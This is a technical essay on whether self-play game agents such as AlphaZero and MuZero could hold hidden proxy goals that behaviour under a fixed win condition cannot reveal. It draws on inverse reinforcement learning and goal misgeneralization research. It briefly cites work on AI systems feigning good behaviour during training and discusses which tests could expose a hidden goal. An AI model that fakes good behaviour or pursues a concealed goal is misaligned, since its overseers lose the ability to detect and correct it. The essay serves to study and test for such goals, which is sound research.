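# Why fixed win conditions cannot reveal proxy goals in self-play agents

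## Self-play, win conditions and the argument to be tested

In self-play, a game-playing program improves by playing against copies or past versions of itself. Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to make the actions that led to high reward more likely. The best-known example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go given only their rules. DeepMind later built MuZero, which also has to learn a model of the game. It trained agents to play Capture the Flag, a team video game, in a similar way, but with a population of thirty different agents instead of copies of one.

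Each of these games has a win condition, the rule that decides who has won. In chess it is checkmate. In Capture the Flag, the team with more flag captures after five minutes wins (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*). A separate rule, the reward function, assigns the numbers used in training. AlphaZero's designers tied its reward directly to the win condition. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a procedure in which the program picks the moves for both sides and only the final position earns a score: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss. Taking a queen earns nothing by itself. Training then adjusts the program's neural network so that its forecasts move closer to the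 actual results, and its move preferences closer to the moves favoured by looking ahead. After enough games, the network gives high forecasts to positions with an extra queen, although its designers never gave it a value for the piece.

### Reward, goals and proxies

A reward is given during training, whereas an agent's goal, if it has one, is a property of the finished agent. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, opens by pointing out that the program receives no reward for winning once training is over, yet plays exactly as before. Its play must therefore come from the agent itself, through its policy (the mapping from situations to actions) and any looking ahead that it does.

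*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) distinguishes the intended objective, R, from the behavioral objective, R′. R is the reward function that the designers used, and R′ is the reward function that the agent appears to optimize. Training on R selects for high R during training but does not guarantee that R′ equals R.

"Goal" is hard to define. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines one published behavioural measure of goal-directedness and finds that it gives odd results in some cases and is impossible to compute in others. For board games, it is enough to say that an agent pursues a goal if that goal correctly predicts its choices, including those in situations it has not met before. This does not imply that the agent has feelings or desires.

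*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) distinguishes terminal goals, which are ends in themselves, from instrumental goals, which are means to an end. These goals can form a chain. A chess player might capture a rook to gain material (the combined worth of her pieces). She wants material because it helps her give checkmate, and she wants checkmate because the rules count it as a win. Winning is her terminal goal, while gaining material and giving checkmate are instrumental.

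Suppose training produces an agent for which the chain stops short of winning. It might collect material for its own sake, or give checkmate for its own sake. Either would be a proxy goal, which differs from the intended goal but correlates with it in training. Langosco and colleagues expect learned proxies to be easier to learn than the real objective, for instance because they give more frequent feedback. Material fits that description well because it changes every few moves, while the result arrives once a game.

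An agent that treats a good means as an end can do very badly, as a small example in Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) shows. The example has three states: a common state worth 0, an instrumental state worth -1, and a terminal goal worth a large number M. The agent can reach the terminal goal only through the instrumental state, and after each success it spends a very long time back in the common state. Suppose the reward function mistakenly credits the instrumental state with M/20. The best policy under that function is to enter the instrumental state and stay there, which gives an average true reward of -1, the worst possible. A chess player doing the equivalent would keep winning pawns and never deliver checkmate. The mistake in Van Roy's example is in the reward function, however, and AlphaZero's reward function contains no such mistake, so if AlphaZero has a proxy goal,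 it acquired that goal under a correct reward.

### Why winning looks like the goal

Van Roy uses chess as an example of a domain where ends and means are clear. The player cares about the queen only to the extent that it helps her win, and the reward is easy to write down: 1 for each winning state, -1 for each losing state and 0 for every other state. An agent's goal should therefore be at least as obvious in chess as in any other domain.

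*The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), bases the case on behaviour, using the leading chess program Stockfish as its example. Nothing the opponent does makes Stockfish drop its goal or go easy out of mercy, and if the opponent blocks one plan, Stockfish finds another. A MIRI staff member who replied to the LessWrong post added that chess programs seem to pursue the single goal of winning, even over very long games. AlphaZero's record also supports this. Silver and colleagues report that it lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish and also won 100-game matches begun from each of the twelve most popular human openings.

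A program that had memorized move sequences would fail when an opponent deviated from them, so flexible play in unfamiliar positions is good evidence that an agent is pursuing some goal, and that this goal is close to winning. It is much weaker evidence about which of the goals close to winning the agent is pursuing. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in a small grid world, where they calculated the probability that a given path came from a goal-directed agent. A policy that always found the goal scored 0.9999, as did a policy that walked competently to where the goal used to be.

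The 2016 version of Stockfish that Silver and colleagues describe searches ahead and rates the positions it reaches with a weighted sum of features that people chose, such as piece values, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. For most of a game, it maximizes a refined count of material and position, which its programmers picked because it correlates with winning.

Even writers who agree that chess programs have a goal name different ones. The Cold Takes blog essay *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* has a chess-playing AI "aim" for a checkmate position, while MIRI describes Stockfish as maximizing its odds of winning. Under the rules of chess, this difference does not matter in any position.

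### The argument

1. The win condition, and with it the reward rule, is the same in every training game and every test game.
2. Under that win condition, some goals other than winning recommend the same moves as winning does. Call one of them G.
3. An agent that pursues G therefore earns the same reward in training as an agent that pursues winning, so the rewards give training no reason to replace one with the other.
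4. An observer of the finished agents sees the same play from both.
5. Consistent winning play therefore supports both goals equally, however many games the observer watches.
6. Only a proxy-distinguishing situation, one in which winning and G call for different actions, can tell them apart.

Step 5 is a plain application of Bayes' rule. The observer's odds between the two goals, after watching, are

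P(winning | play) / P(G | play) = [P(play | winning) / P(play | G)] × [P(winning) / P(G)]

If both goals predict the same play, the middle bracket equals 1 and the odds stay the same, however many games the observer sees. The observer may still have good reasons to favour winning, such as its simplicity or knowledge of how the agent works, but those reasons enter through the last bracket and the games add nothing to them. Training may also favour one goal, since networks learn some patterns more readily than others, but the play does not reveal this either.

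The argument mostly applies general results to games. Langosco and colleagues studied single agents in mazes and arcade-style levels, not self-play. They connect their findings to the older problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, where several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. *Chess bots do not have goals* comes closest to stating the argument for game programs, with the claim that many utility functions (rankings of outcomes) look like "trying to win" as long as the program can only make valid chess moves. However, the post relies on behaviour outside legal play. Its examples are programs that fail to seek out more games or to react when an opponent makes an illegal move. A critic can fairly answer that such inaction is not evidence about a program's goals if the program has no way to perceive or do these things, and the MIRI staff member did say that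 chess systems are safe because their range of actions is so small, not because they lack goals. The six steps above avoid this dispute because they need only two goals that differ over what should happen on the board.

### Statistical and rule-bound proxies

Everything hangs on step 2, and how far it holds depends on the proxy.

Material is a poor candidate for G because it is a *statistical proxy*. It usually accompanies winning, but the two conflict in some legal positions. For example, when giving up the queen forces mate, an agent that valued material would keep the queen. A few such positions can be enough to distinguish the two goals. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent pursuing winning would play a certain kind of sacrifice nine times in ten, and an agent pursuing material would play it one time in ten. Each sacrifice observed multiplies the odds that the agent is pursuing winning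 rather than material by nine, so three sacrifices raise even odds to 729 to 1.

Checkmate is different. An agent could have the terminal goal of mating the enemy king and keeping its own king from being mated. If players finish their games on the board, without clocks or resignations, this goal coincides with winning in every legal game. The agent is hypothetical, but no amount of ordinary chess could show that a real program doesn't share its goal. Such a goal is a *rule-bound proxy*, one that differs from winning only if the rules change, for example to a variant in which the side that gives checkmate loses.

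For a position s, let B(s) be the set of moves that are best for winning and B_G(s) the set that are best for the proxy goal G. If G is a rule-bound proxy, B_G(s) = B(s) in every legal position. If G is a statistical proxy, the two sets usually overlap, but they have no move in common in at least one legal position.

| Game | Possible goal | Where it parts from winning | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
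| Chess | Hold as much material as possible | A queen sacrifice that forces mate | Statistical |
| Chess | Give checkmate and avoid suffering it | Only under a changed win condition | Rule-bound |
| Go | Win by as many points as possible | A safe small win against a risky large one | Statistical |
| Go | Finish with more points than the opponent | Only under a changed win condition | Rule-bound |
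| Capture the Flag | Capture as many flags as possible | A one-flag lead with seconds left, when defence is safer | Statistical |

The Go rows show how similar the two kinds can be. "More points than the opponent" and "as many more points as possible" sound nearly alike, but only a player with the first goal will give up points to secure a lead. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues, 2022) treats score and win rate as rival rewards for training, a comparison that would be pointless if both always led to the same play.

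Statistical proxies also face pressure in training. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, argues that a goal which is easy to separate from reward, such as curiosity, is also easy to catch, because trainers can put the system in a situation where the goal leads to poorly rewarded behaviour and then penalize that behaviour. Self-play creates many such situations without anyone designing them, since a copy of the agent that learns to exploit a preference for material will win games by doing so. A rule-bound proxy never leads to poorly rewarded behaviour, so self-play cannot expose it in this way.

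### What a test can change

A tester who wants to know which goal an agent has can vary three things.

*Positions or layouts.* The game starts from an unusual position or on a new map, but the win condition stays the same. Langosco and colleagues ran this kind of test in CoinRun, a platform game, by moving the coin to a new place while keeping it as the only source of reward. Such a test can expose a statistical proxy only if the tester picks positions where the proxy and winning disagree. New positions where they agree just add more factors of 1.

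A new opponent can lead the game to positions that an agent would never reach against its own copies, and an opponent trying to find weaknesses will search for them far more efficiently than a tester who picks positions at random. But in chess or Go, the opponent's actions affect the agent only through the legal positions they produce. Like changing the positions directly, changing the opponent can therefore expose statistical proxies but not rule-bound ones.

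Of the three, only changing the win condition can expose a rule-bound proxy, but the results are the hardest to interpret. An agent that does badly under a new rule may be pursuing the wrong goal with its skill intact, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization, or it may lack the skill the new game demands, which is a capability failure. The agent also needs some way to find out that the rule has changed. AlphaZero's network takes a board position and outputs move probabilities and a predicted result, but nothing in its input specifies what counts as a win. The network alone will therefore give the same output for the same position under the opposite rule, whether training fitted it to winning or only to checkmate.

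## Why play under one reward rule fits many goals

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the study of how to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which goes from a reward function to a policy. A reward function fits the behaviour if it would make the agent's policy a good one. Researchers have known since the late 1990s that usually more than one reward function fits, however much behaviour they observe. This problem is called *unidentifiability*.

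An observer can remove some of this ambiguity by watching the agent in better-chosen situations, but some remains whichever situations the observer chooses. A game small enough to solve by hand has examples of both kinds.

### A game with one pile of stones

Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player who leaves exactly three stones can always win. If the opponent takes one, she takes the remaining two, and if the opponent takes two, she takes the remaining one. The same strategy works for any multiple of three, so the best play is to leave a multiple of three whenever possible. If the pile is already a multiple of three, every move loses against a good opponent.

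Suppose an agent plays this game well, and an observer considers three goals it might have. The table shows the best move for each goal, and its last row shows the best move for winning after the rule changes.

| Stones in the pile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win | 1 | 2 | either | 1 | 2 | either | 1 | 2 |
| Take the last stone | 1 | 2 | either | 1 | 2 | either | 1 | 2 |
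| Take as many as possible each move | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Win, when taking the last stone loses | 1 | 1 | 2 | either | 1 | 2 | either | 1 |

The goals "win" and "take the last stone" produce identical play, because under the ordinary rule, taking the last stone wins. An agent whose goal is "take as many as possible each move" also makes the winning move from two, five and eight stones, and from three or six the position is lost anyway. From four stones, the winning move is to take one, but this agent takes two and the opponent takes the last two.

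The observer can notice this only when the agent faces a pile of four. If every game starts with five stones and the greedy agent moves first, it takes two, leaves three, and then takes whatever the opponent leaves. It wins every game and never faces a pile of four.

If the win condition is reversed, taking the last stone loses (this is called *misère* play). From a pile of five, a win-seeker who knows the new rule takes one stone. That leaves four, and good play can then force the opponent to take the last stone. A last-stone-seeker takes two, because only that move guarantees it the last stone. Even under the new rule, the two goals conflict only at piles of two, five, eight and so on. In every other pile, at least one move suits both.

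### Differences that no behaviour can reveal

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish *experimental* unidentifiability, which a better experiment can remove, from *representational* unidentifiability, which remains whatever the experiment.

The choice of units is one source of representational unidentifiability. Amin and Singh prove that the reward functions R and αR + c, for any positive α and any constant c, produce the same optimal policies in every environment. In the stone game, an agent that gets +1 for a win and -1 for a loss plays the same as one that gets 100 for a win and 0 for a loss (multiply by 50 and add 50). In a game that ends, the constant has to be added once, to the final reward, because a bonus for each move would give a player a reason to prolong the game.

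The other source is indifference. If an agent's reward is the same whatever happens, every policy is optimal for it, including perfect play. No sequence of experiments can logically rule this out, so Amin and Singh only require a method to recover rewards that are not constant. In practice, this is mostly not a problem, because an indifferent agent that chose by coin toss would be unlikely to keep playing perfectly. In piles where only one of its two moves wins, it would choose correctly half the time, and would do so twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts.

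A third kind of invisible difference looks much more like a real difference in goals. *Potential-based shaping* adds two terms to the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. The potential function Φ assigns a number to every state, and must assign 0 when the game is over. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) credits the method to Ng and colleagues (1999) and notes that it preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

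To see why, take chess with γ = 1, and let Φ be the material balance, the agent's pieces minus the opponent's, counted in pawns. The agent now gains 5 when it captures a rook and loses 9 when it gives up its queen. It seems to be playing for material. But over a whole game, from the starting position s₀ to the end s_T, the added terms come to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) = −Φ(s₀)

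Every intermediate balance is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel, and Φ(s_T) is 0 by definition. This leaves a constant that depends only on the starting position. In ordinary chess, that constant is 0 because both sides start with the same pieces.

Suppose the agent wins a rook (+5), later sacrifices its queen (−9), and then gives checkmate. Its material balance is −4 just before the mate and resets to 0 when the game ends, so the mating move adds +4. The material rewards total 5 − 9 + 4 = 0, leaving only the +1 for winning. An optimal player with this reward function therefore sacrifices its queen in the same positions as one rewarded only for winning. An observer can't tell the two apart by giving them new openings or opponents, or by changing the rules, provided that Φ is 0 wherever the new rules end the game.

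An agent can be rewarded for captures and still play purely for the result, as long as those rewards net to zero by the end of the game. This is why Φ must be 0 at the end. If the agent could keep its final balance, finishing with an extra queen would be worth nine times as much as winning. The agent would put off an easy checkmate to collect more pieces, and this would soon show in ordinary games.

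### What one set of rules leaves open

Amin and Singh illustrate experimental unidentifiability with a maze in which an agent always walks by a shortest route to a square x. This policy fits two explanations. Either x may be the only square with a reward, or another square, y, may have a smaller reward, and the agent passes through y when this does not lengthen the trip to x. When the experimenter moves the walls but keeps the rewards the same, the agent's new route reveals that y is rewarding. A third maze with the same rewards shows roughly how rewarding y is, because the agent prefers y if it is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away.

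A single maze can leave a lot of ambiguity. In simulations on 10 × 10 grids, Amin and Singh gave one square a reward of 10, five squares a reward of 1, and the rest nothing. They tried many mazes, one at a time, and used a standard method to choose among the reward functions that fit. Even in the best of these attempts, the error on the worst square averaged more than 5.

In the stone game, no experiment under the ordinary rule can show whether an agent's goal is "win" or "take the last stone", and Skalse and colleagues' analysis explains why. They attach rewards to transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. If the environment never allows a transition, its reward can have any value without affecting the agent's policy. Under the ordinary rule, "take the last stone and lose" is one of these impossible transitions. The win-seeker's reward function gives it −1, and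 the last-stone-seeker's gives it +1. The two functions give the same reward to every possible transition, so ordinary games cannot distinguish them. Likewise, the reward function for any rule-bound proxy differs from the one for winning only on transitions that the rules exclude, apart from the invisible differences described above.

This also limits what an observer can predict when new rules change the consequences of some moves. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any expected rewards assigned to those moves, some reward function produces those values under the new rules and still fits the old behaviour perfectly. An observer who has only watched ordinary play, and who assumes nothing more about the agent's goal, therefore has no basis for predicting how it will value the changed moves. The proof needs rewards that can depend on the next state, as a reward for winning does when the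 rules decide which final state is a win.

Real observers usually have less information than these results assume. They see finished games, not the agent's full policy, and an optimal agent's games reveal its choices only in the positions it reaches, as with the greedy stone player who always starts from five. But an agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more than a perfect one. A perfect player who takes one stone from a pile of four shows that this move is better than taking two, but not by how much. If a player errs more often when the mistake loses less reward, observers can estimate the difference from how often it errs. Skalse and colleagues show that if the noise follows a known exponential formula, a noisy policy determines the reward function up to potential-based shaping and changes that leave each move's average reward the same. A perfect policy leaves a wider range of possibilities,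 because it fits every reward function that makes the same moves best.

### Three classes of goal

The stone game has three classes of goals. Each row of the table compares one alternative with an agent that gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing.

| Alternative goal | Where its best play differs | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win, scored as 100 for a win and 0 for a loss | Nowhere, under any rules | Never separable by behaviour |
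| Win, plus a point for leaving a multiple of three, deducted at the next move | Nowhere, under any rules | Never separable by behaviour |
| Take the last stone | Piles of 2, 5, 8 … when taking the last stone loses | Separable only by new rules |
| Take as many as possible each move | Piles of 4, 7, 10 … under the ordinary rule | Separable inside the game |

The extra point in the second row is potential-based shaping, where Φ is 1 when the opponent faces a nonzero multiple of three stones and 0 otherwise. Statistical proxies can be separated from the true goal within the existing game, but separating rule-bound proxies requires new rules.

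Amin and Singh regard representational differences as superficial, because reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment describe the same incentives. This seems right for anyone who wants to know what an agent will do. Missing a hidden preference for material would never matter to a tester if that preference cancels out in every game, whereas missing a goal of taking the last stone might matter as soon as someone changed the rule.

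### What equilibrium play reveals

In a game, unlike a maze, the value of a move depends on what an opponent does, so a player's strategy can be optimal only relative to the opponent's. Inverse game theory usually assumes instead that the players are in a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither could do better by changing strategy alone. Chess and the stone game are *zero-sum*, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss. In such games, equilibrium play also guarantees each player the best result that a perfect opponent would allow.

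Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, worked out which rewards fit equilibrium play in zero-sum games with many states, assuming that the observer knows both players' complete strategies. Many different reward functions can satisfy the resulting linear inequalities, so the observer has to choose among them using prior beliefs. In a simplified soccer game, an agent that played by the rewards inferred with the weakest priors would have no chance of winning, while the rewards inferred with the strongest priors were essentially as good as the true ones.

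Rewards are especially hard to infer for outcomes that the players never reach. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a game that is not zero-sum, in which two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. An observer who sees both choose the stag every time can infer that neither would gain by switching to the hare alone, but the rewards when both choose the hare could be anything. Some of the reward functions that fit this behavior give the game different equilibria.

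Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, ask how many games an observer would have to watch to find the whole set of payoffs that fit the players' behavior. They study one-shot games, both zero-sum and otherwise, in which two players choose their actions at the same time. The set always includes the all-zero payoff table, which fits any equilibrium. Finding the rest of the set can be impossible with any finite amount of data. Suppose a player always chooses the second of two actions. Then the second action must be at least as good for her as the first. But if she chooses the first action once in a million games, an exact equilibrium requires the two to be equally good, which allows a much narrower set of payoffs. A few thousand games would look the same either way.

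Barbara and colleagues restore learnability by assuming that players take each action they use with at least some minimum probability. The lower that probability, the more games an observer has to watch. For a 95% chance of seeing an action that a player takes once in a hundred games, an observer needs about 300 games. Alternatively, they look for payoffs under which the observed play is only approximately an equilibrium, which removes the sudden jump between the two sets.

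If players randomize in a known way, an observer can sometimes work out a single set of payoffs from their play. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study two-player zero-sum games in a *quantal response equilibrium*, where both players choose better actions more often but choose every action sometimes. An observer who knows how random the players are can calculate the difference between two actions' expected payoffs from the ratio of their probabilities. With m actions for one player and n for the other, this yields m + n − 2 equations. A three-by-three payoff table has nine unknown entries but gives only four equations, so the observer cannot recover it in general. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that the payoffs depend on known features through a smaller number of parameters. They prove that the parameters are unique exactly when the equations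 contain as many independent constraints as there are parameters. Otherwise, many different payoffs fit the same play. They extend the approach to zero-sum games with many states, under similar further assumptions.

All these results concern observers who watch one pair of strategies. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, show what an observer can gain by varying one of the two strategies. In their setting, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower with unknown rewards responds to it, with some randomness. The follower's response depends only on the average reward of each of its actions against the leader's strategy. Suppose one of the follower's actions gives it 4 against the leader's first action and 0 against the second. If the leader plays both actions equally often, the average is 2, the same as for an action that always gives 2. If the leader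 always plays the first action, the averages are 4 and 2, and the leader can see the difference in the follower's responses.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no single strategy guarantees that the leader will learn to play well against the follower, even with infinitely many observations. Their algorithm chooses new strategies for the leader as it learns, and its shortfall from the best possible result after K rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K.

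This is good evidence that varied opponents reveal more than a fixed one, although the proof covers one-shot games with a leader, not board games. For the stone game, it means new opponents could lead the greedy agent to a pile of four, but they could not expose a last-stone-seeker, whose goal is a rule-bound proxy.

### Identifying a reward from several environments

If the experimenter can redesign the environment at will, experimental unidentifiability disappears. Amin and Singh prove this with a procedure that starts by pairing up the states. The experimenter builds an environment in which the agent can either stay in one state of a pair or move to the other, and its choices show which state of each pair it prefers. Repeating this with the preferred states halves the number of candidates each round, so finding the best of a hundred states takes about seven rounds. A similar search finds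 the worst. For every other state, the experimenter then lets the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent gives the reward of that state on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required.

Nobody can redesign chess that freely, but two environments are often enough if the agent is noisy in the right way. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider agents that maximize reward plus a bonus for spreading their choices over several actions. A number λ sets the size of the bonus. The probability of action a in state s is then

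π(a|s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)] / λ)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking the action and continuing optimally, and V(s) is the value of the state. With only one environment, Cao and colleagues show that any function v can serve as the value function. For each v there is exactly one reward function that explains the policy:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and T gives their probabilities. Counting unknowns explains the result. With ten states and two actions, the reward function has twenty numbers, but the policy supplies only ten, since the two probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves ten numbers free, one for each state.

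Suppose the observer also sees the optimal policy for the same reward function in a second environment, where actions have different effects or the agent discounts the future at a different rate. The formula must give the same f in both environments. This gives twenty equations, one for each pair of state and action, with twenty unknowns, the values of the ten states in each environment. If the environments differ enough, the solution is unique except for a constant, which never affects behaviour.

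*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an easy way to check whether the two environments differ enough. For each action, it places the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where I is the identity matrix and T₁ and T₂ contain the action's transition probabilities in the two environments. It then stacks the results for all actions. The observer can recover the reward function up to a constant if and only if the rank of the stacked matrix (its number of independent columns) is one less than twice the number of states, or 19 in the example.

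They also found that no number of environments is enough when part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. For example, an agent might get extra reward on rainy days whatever it does, and its behaviour would never show this. The ambiguity in this example is harmless because the extra reward doesn't affect how the agent acts.

Recovery up to a constant is compatible with the earlier claim that potential-based shaping is invisible in every environment, because Cao and colleagues only allow rewards to depend on the state and the action, whereas shaping also depends on the next state. In ordinary chess, the position and the move determine the next position, so a fixed list of rewards for every move in every position could match the shaped rewards exactly. But in a variant where captured pieces go straight back on the board, shaping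 by material balance gives nothing for capturing a rook, since the balance has not changed. The fixed list still gives 5, so an agent that follows it has a reason to keep capturing the same rook. The fixed list is therefore a rule-bound proxy, while the shaped reward stays invisible.

The reversed stone game fits into this framework if the rules of the game count as part of the environment. An agent's reward function can then stay fixed at +1 for winning and −1 for losing, while the rules change whether taking the last stone wins or loses. Suppose a noisy agent with λ = 0.5 faces a pile of two stones. For either goal, one move leads to +1 and the other to −1, so the agent is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to choose the better one. Under the ordinary rule, taking two is better for both goals, so the observer learns nothing about the agent's goal. Under the reversed rule, taking one is better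 for the win-seeker and taking two is better for the last-stone-seeker, so a single move changes the odds between the two goals by a factor of about 55.

Reversing the rule would not meet Cao and colleagues' condition for recovering the whole reward function. The reversal leaves the effect of every earlier move unchanged, so adjustments like shaping are still possible in the larger piles. But a tester can decide between two particular goals without recovering the whole function, using a single position where the two goals lead to different moves.

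The obstacle to identifying a goal is therefore a lack of proxy-distinguishing situations, not the fixed reward. In Amin and Singh's mazes and Cao and colleagues' two environments, the observer can work out the agent's reward function even though it never changes. Moving the coin in Langosco and colleagues' platform game likewise changes the environment but not the reward. A fixed win condition matters because it rules out some proxy-distinguishing situations, such as taking the last stone and losing.

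The tester also has to describe the states finely enough. These theorems are about recovering rewards for the states and actions the tester lists. If the list has a single entry for "took the last stone and won", the tester can recover the reward for that entry without learning whether the agent was trying to take the last stone or to win.

### Agents that are not optimal

The positive results assume that the agent knows the rules of each environment and behaves optimally there, or near-optimally with a known pattern of noise. A trained network may not meet these assumptions, because it learned to play well in the games it trained on, and a new rule does not automatically lead to a new policy.

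Suppose a network trained on the ordinary stone game takes two stones from a pile of five after the rule has changed. A network with no input for the rule, like AlphaZero's, would make this move whatever its goal was, so an observer can't use the theorems to conclude that its goal is to take the last stone. Retraining the network under the new rule doesn't solve the problem, because that would reward winning under the new rule and might replace the goal the tester wanted to measure.

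Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that inferring reward from behaviour requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent's reward function produces its actions, and that in practice this model is always somewhat wrong. They are writing about people, whose decisions are too complex for any simple model, but the point applies at least as well to a network outside its training conditions. For instance, the exponential formula that Cao and colleagues rely on describes an agent that solves a particular optimization problem exactly, and training only approximates a solution.

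Learning the behavioural model from the same data does not solve the problem either. Skalse and Abate report that Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved several impossibility theorems about inferring an agent's goal and how it chooses actions at the same time. Preferring simple explanations does not help, since absurd explanations can be simple too. In the stone game, a player who tries to win and always picks the best move behaves exactly like one who tries to lose and always picks the worst move for that goal.

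Suppose an agent takes two stones from a pile of four. It may have the greedy goal and pursue it perfectly, or it may be trying to win but able to look only one move ahead, taking two by habit when it sees no immediate win. Either kind of agent would also take two from a pile of five or seven, so a tester needs evidence about the agent's skill as well as its choices to tell them apart. Experiments on goal misgeneralization need the same kind of evidence.

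The negative result for rule-bound proxies holds even when play is not optimal. Suppose a programmer trains one network with +1 for winning the stone game and another with +1 for taking the last stone, using the same code and the same random numbers. Both networks receive the same rewards in every training game, so they end up identical, including any mistakes they make. They will also behave identically if someone later tests them under the reversed rule. That test could still show which goal better predicts their play, but the programmer's choice of reward could not explain the result, because it made no difference to either network.

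## What is built into AlphaZero, MuZero and the Capture the Flag agents

An agent's design can be evidence for one goal over another even when both goals predict the same play. DeepMind described all three agents' designs in enough detail to trace where the actual result of a game influences the agent and where a learned prediction is used instead.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies. For chess, the network receives 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers. Most show the current position and the seven before it, and the rest give details such as castling rights and the move count. The network returns a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves and a number v, its forecast of the result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win).

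The search uses these outputs to choose a move, running 800 simulations per move in training. Each simulation starts from the current position and works down the tree, selecting moves based on a high probability from the network, good results in earlier simulations and a low number of previous visits. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network predicts the game's result, and the search includes this prediction in the average value of each move that led there. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move that was explored in the most simulations.

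Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules, so when a simulation reaches the end of a game, the score comes from the rules instead of the network. Suppose ten simulations have tried a certain move. Nine stopped at unfinished positions, for which the network forecast 0.2, and one reached checkmate, worth 1. The average is (9 × 0.2 + 1) / 10 = 0.28, with 0.1 from the rules and 0.18 from the forecasts. Near the end of a game, the rules can contribute most of the total. In the opening they contribute almost nothing, even though AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second in its matches, or 4.8 million in the minute it had for each move.

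Training adjusts the network to reduce

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the forecast v with the actual result z. A forecast of 0.4 adds 0.36 to the loss if the player wins and 1.96 if the player loses. The second term brings the network's move probabilities p closer to π, the share of simulations that the search gave to each move. The third keeps the network's parameters θ small. So the result corrects the forecasts directly, but it affects the move probabilities only through the search, which relied mostly on forecasts.

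Maximising z differs slightly from maximising the chance of winning, because z is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, estimated its probability of winning, whereas AlphaZero estimates the average result. The two targets favour the same moves in Go, where these programs' games end only in wins and losses, but they can conflict in chess. For example, a risky line that wins 40% of the time and loses 60% offers a better chance of winning than a certain draw, but its average result is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so a player maximising its average result takes the draw.

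The training set-up also includes a small proxy goal, set by a rule. Silver and colleagues stopped chess and shogi games that ran past a maximum length and counted them as draws. In training, "win" and "win before the cutoff" were therefore the same goal, and the two would differ only if someone removed the cutoff. The network's input includes the move count, so the network could in principle have learned to predict draws as the cutoff approached.

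### MuZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists three things that AlphaZero's search takes from the rules: the position that follows a move, the legal moves, and whether the game is over. MuZero has no copy of the rules to search with, so its search looks up the legal moves in the current position and uses a learned model for everything further ahead.

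MuZero's model has three parts. The first turns the recent board positions into a set of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a move and produces the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and a forecast of the result, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position. Training makes these predictions accurate for the current position and five moves beyond it. A hidden state does not have to encode a complete chess position, as long as it leads to good predictions.

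MuZero's search gives finished games no special treatment. If a line of moves ends in checkmate, the search scores it with the network's forecast of the result, as it would any other line. The search can even continue past the mate, into moves that are impossible in a real game. Schrittwieser and colleagues handled this by training the network as though a finished game stayed in its final state forever, so that it should keep forecasting the same result however far the search continues. MuZero can also predict rewards along the way, which it needs for video games, but they left reward prediction out of training for board games, so the search gets the result only from the forecast.

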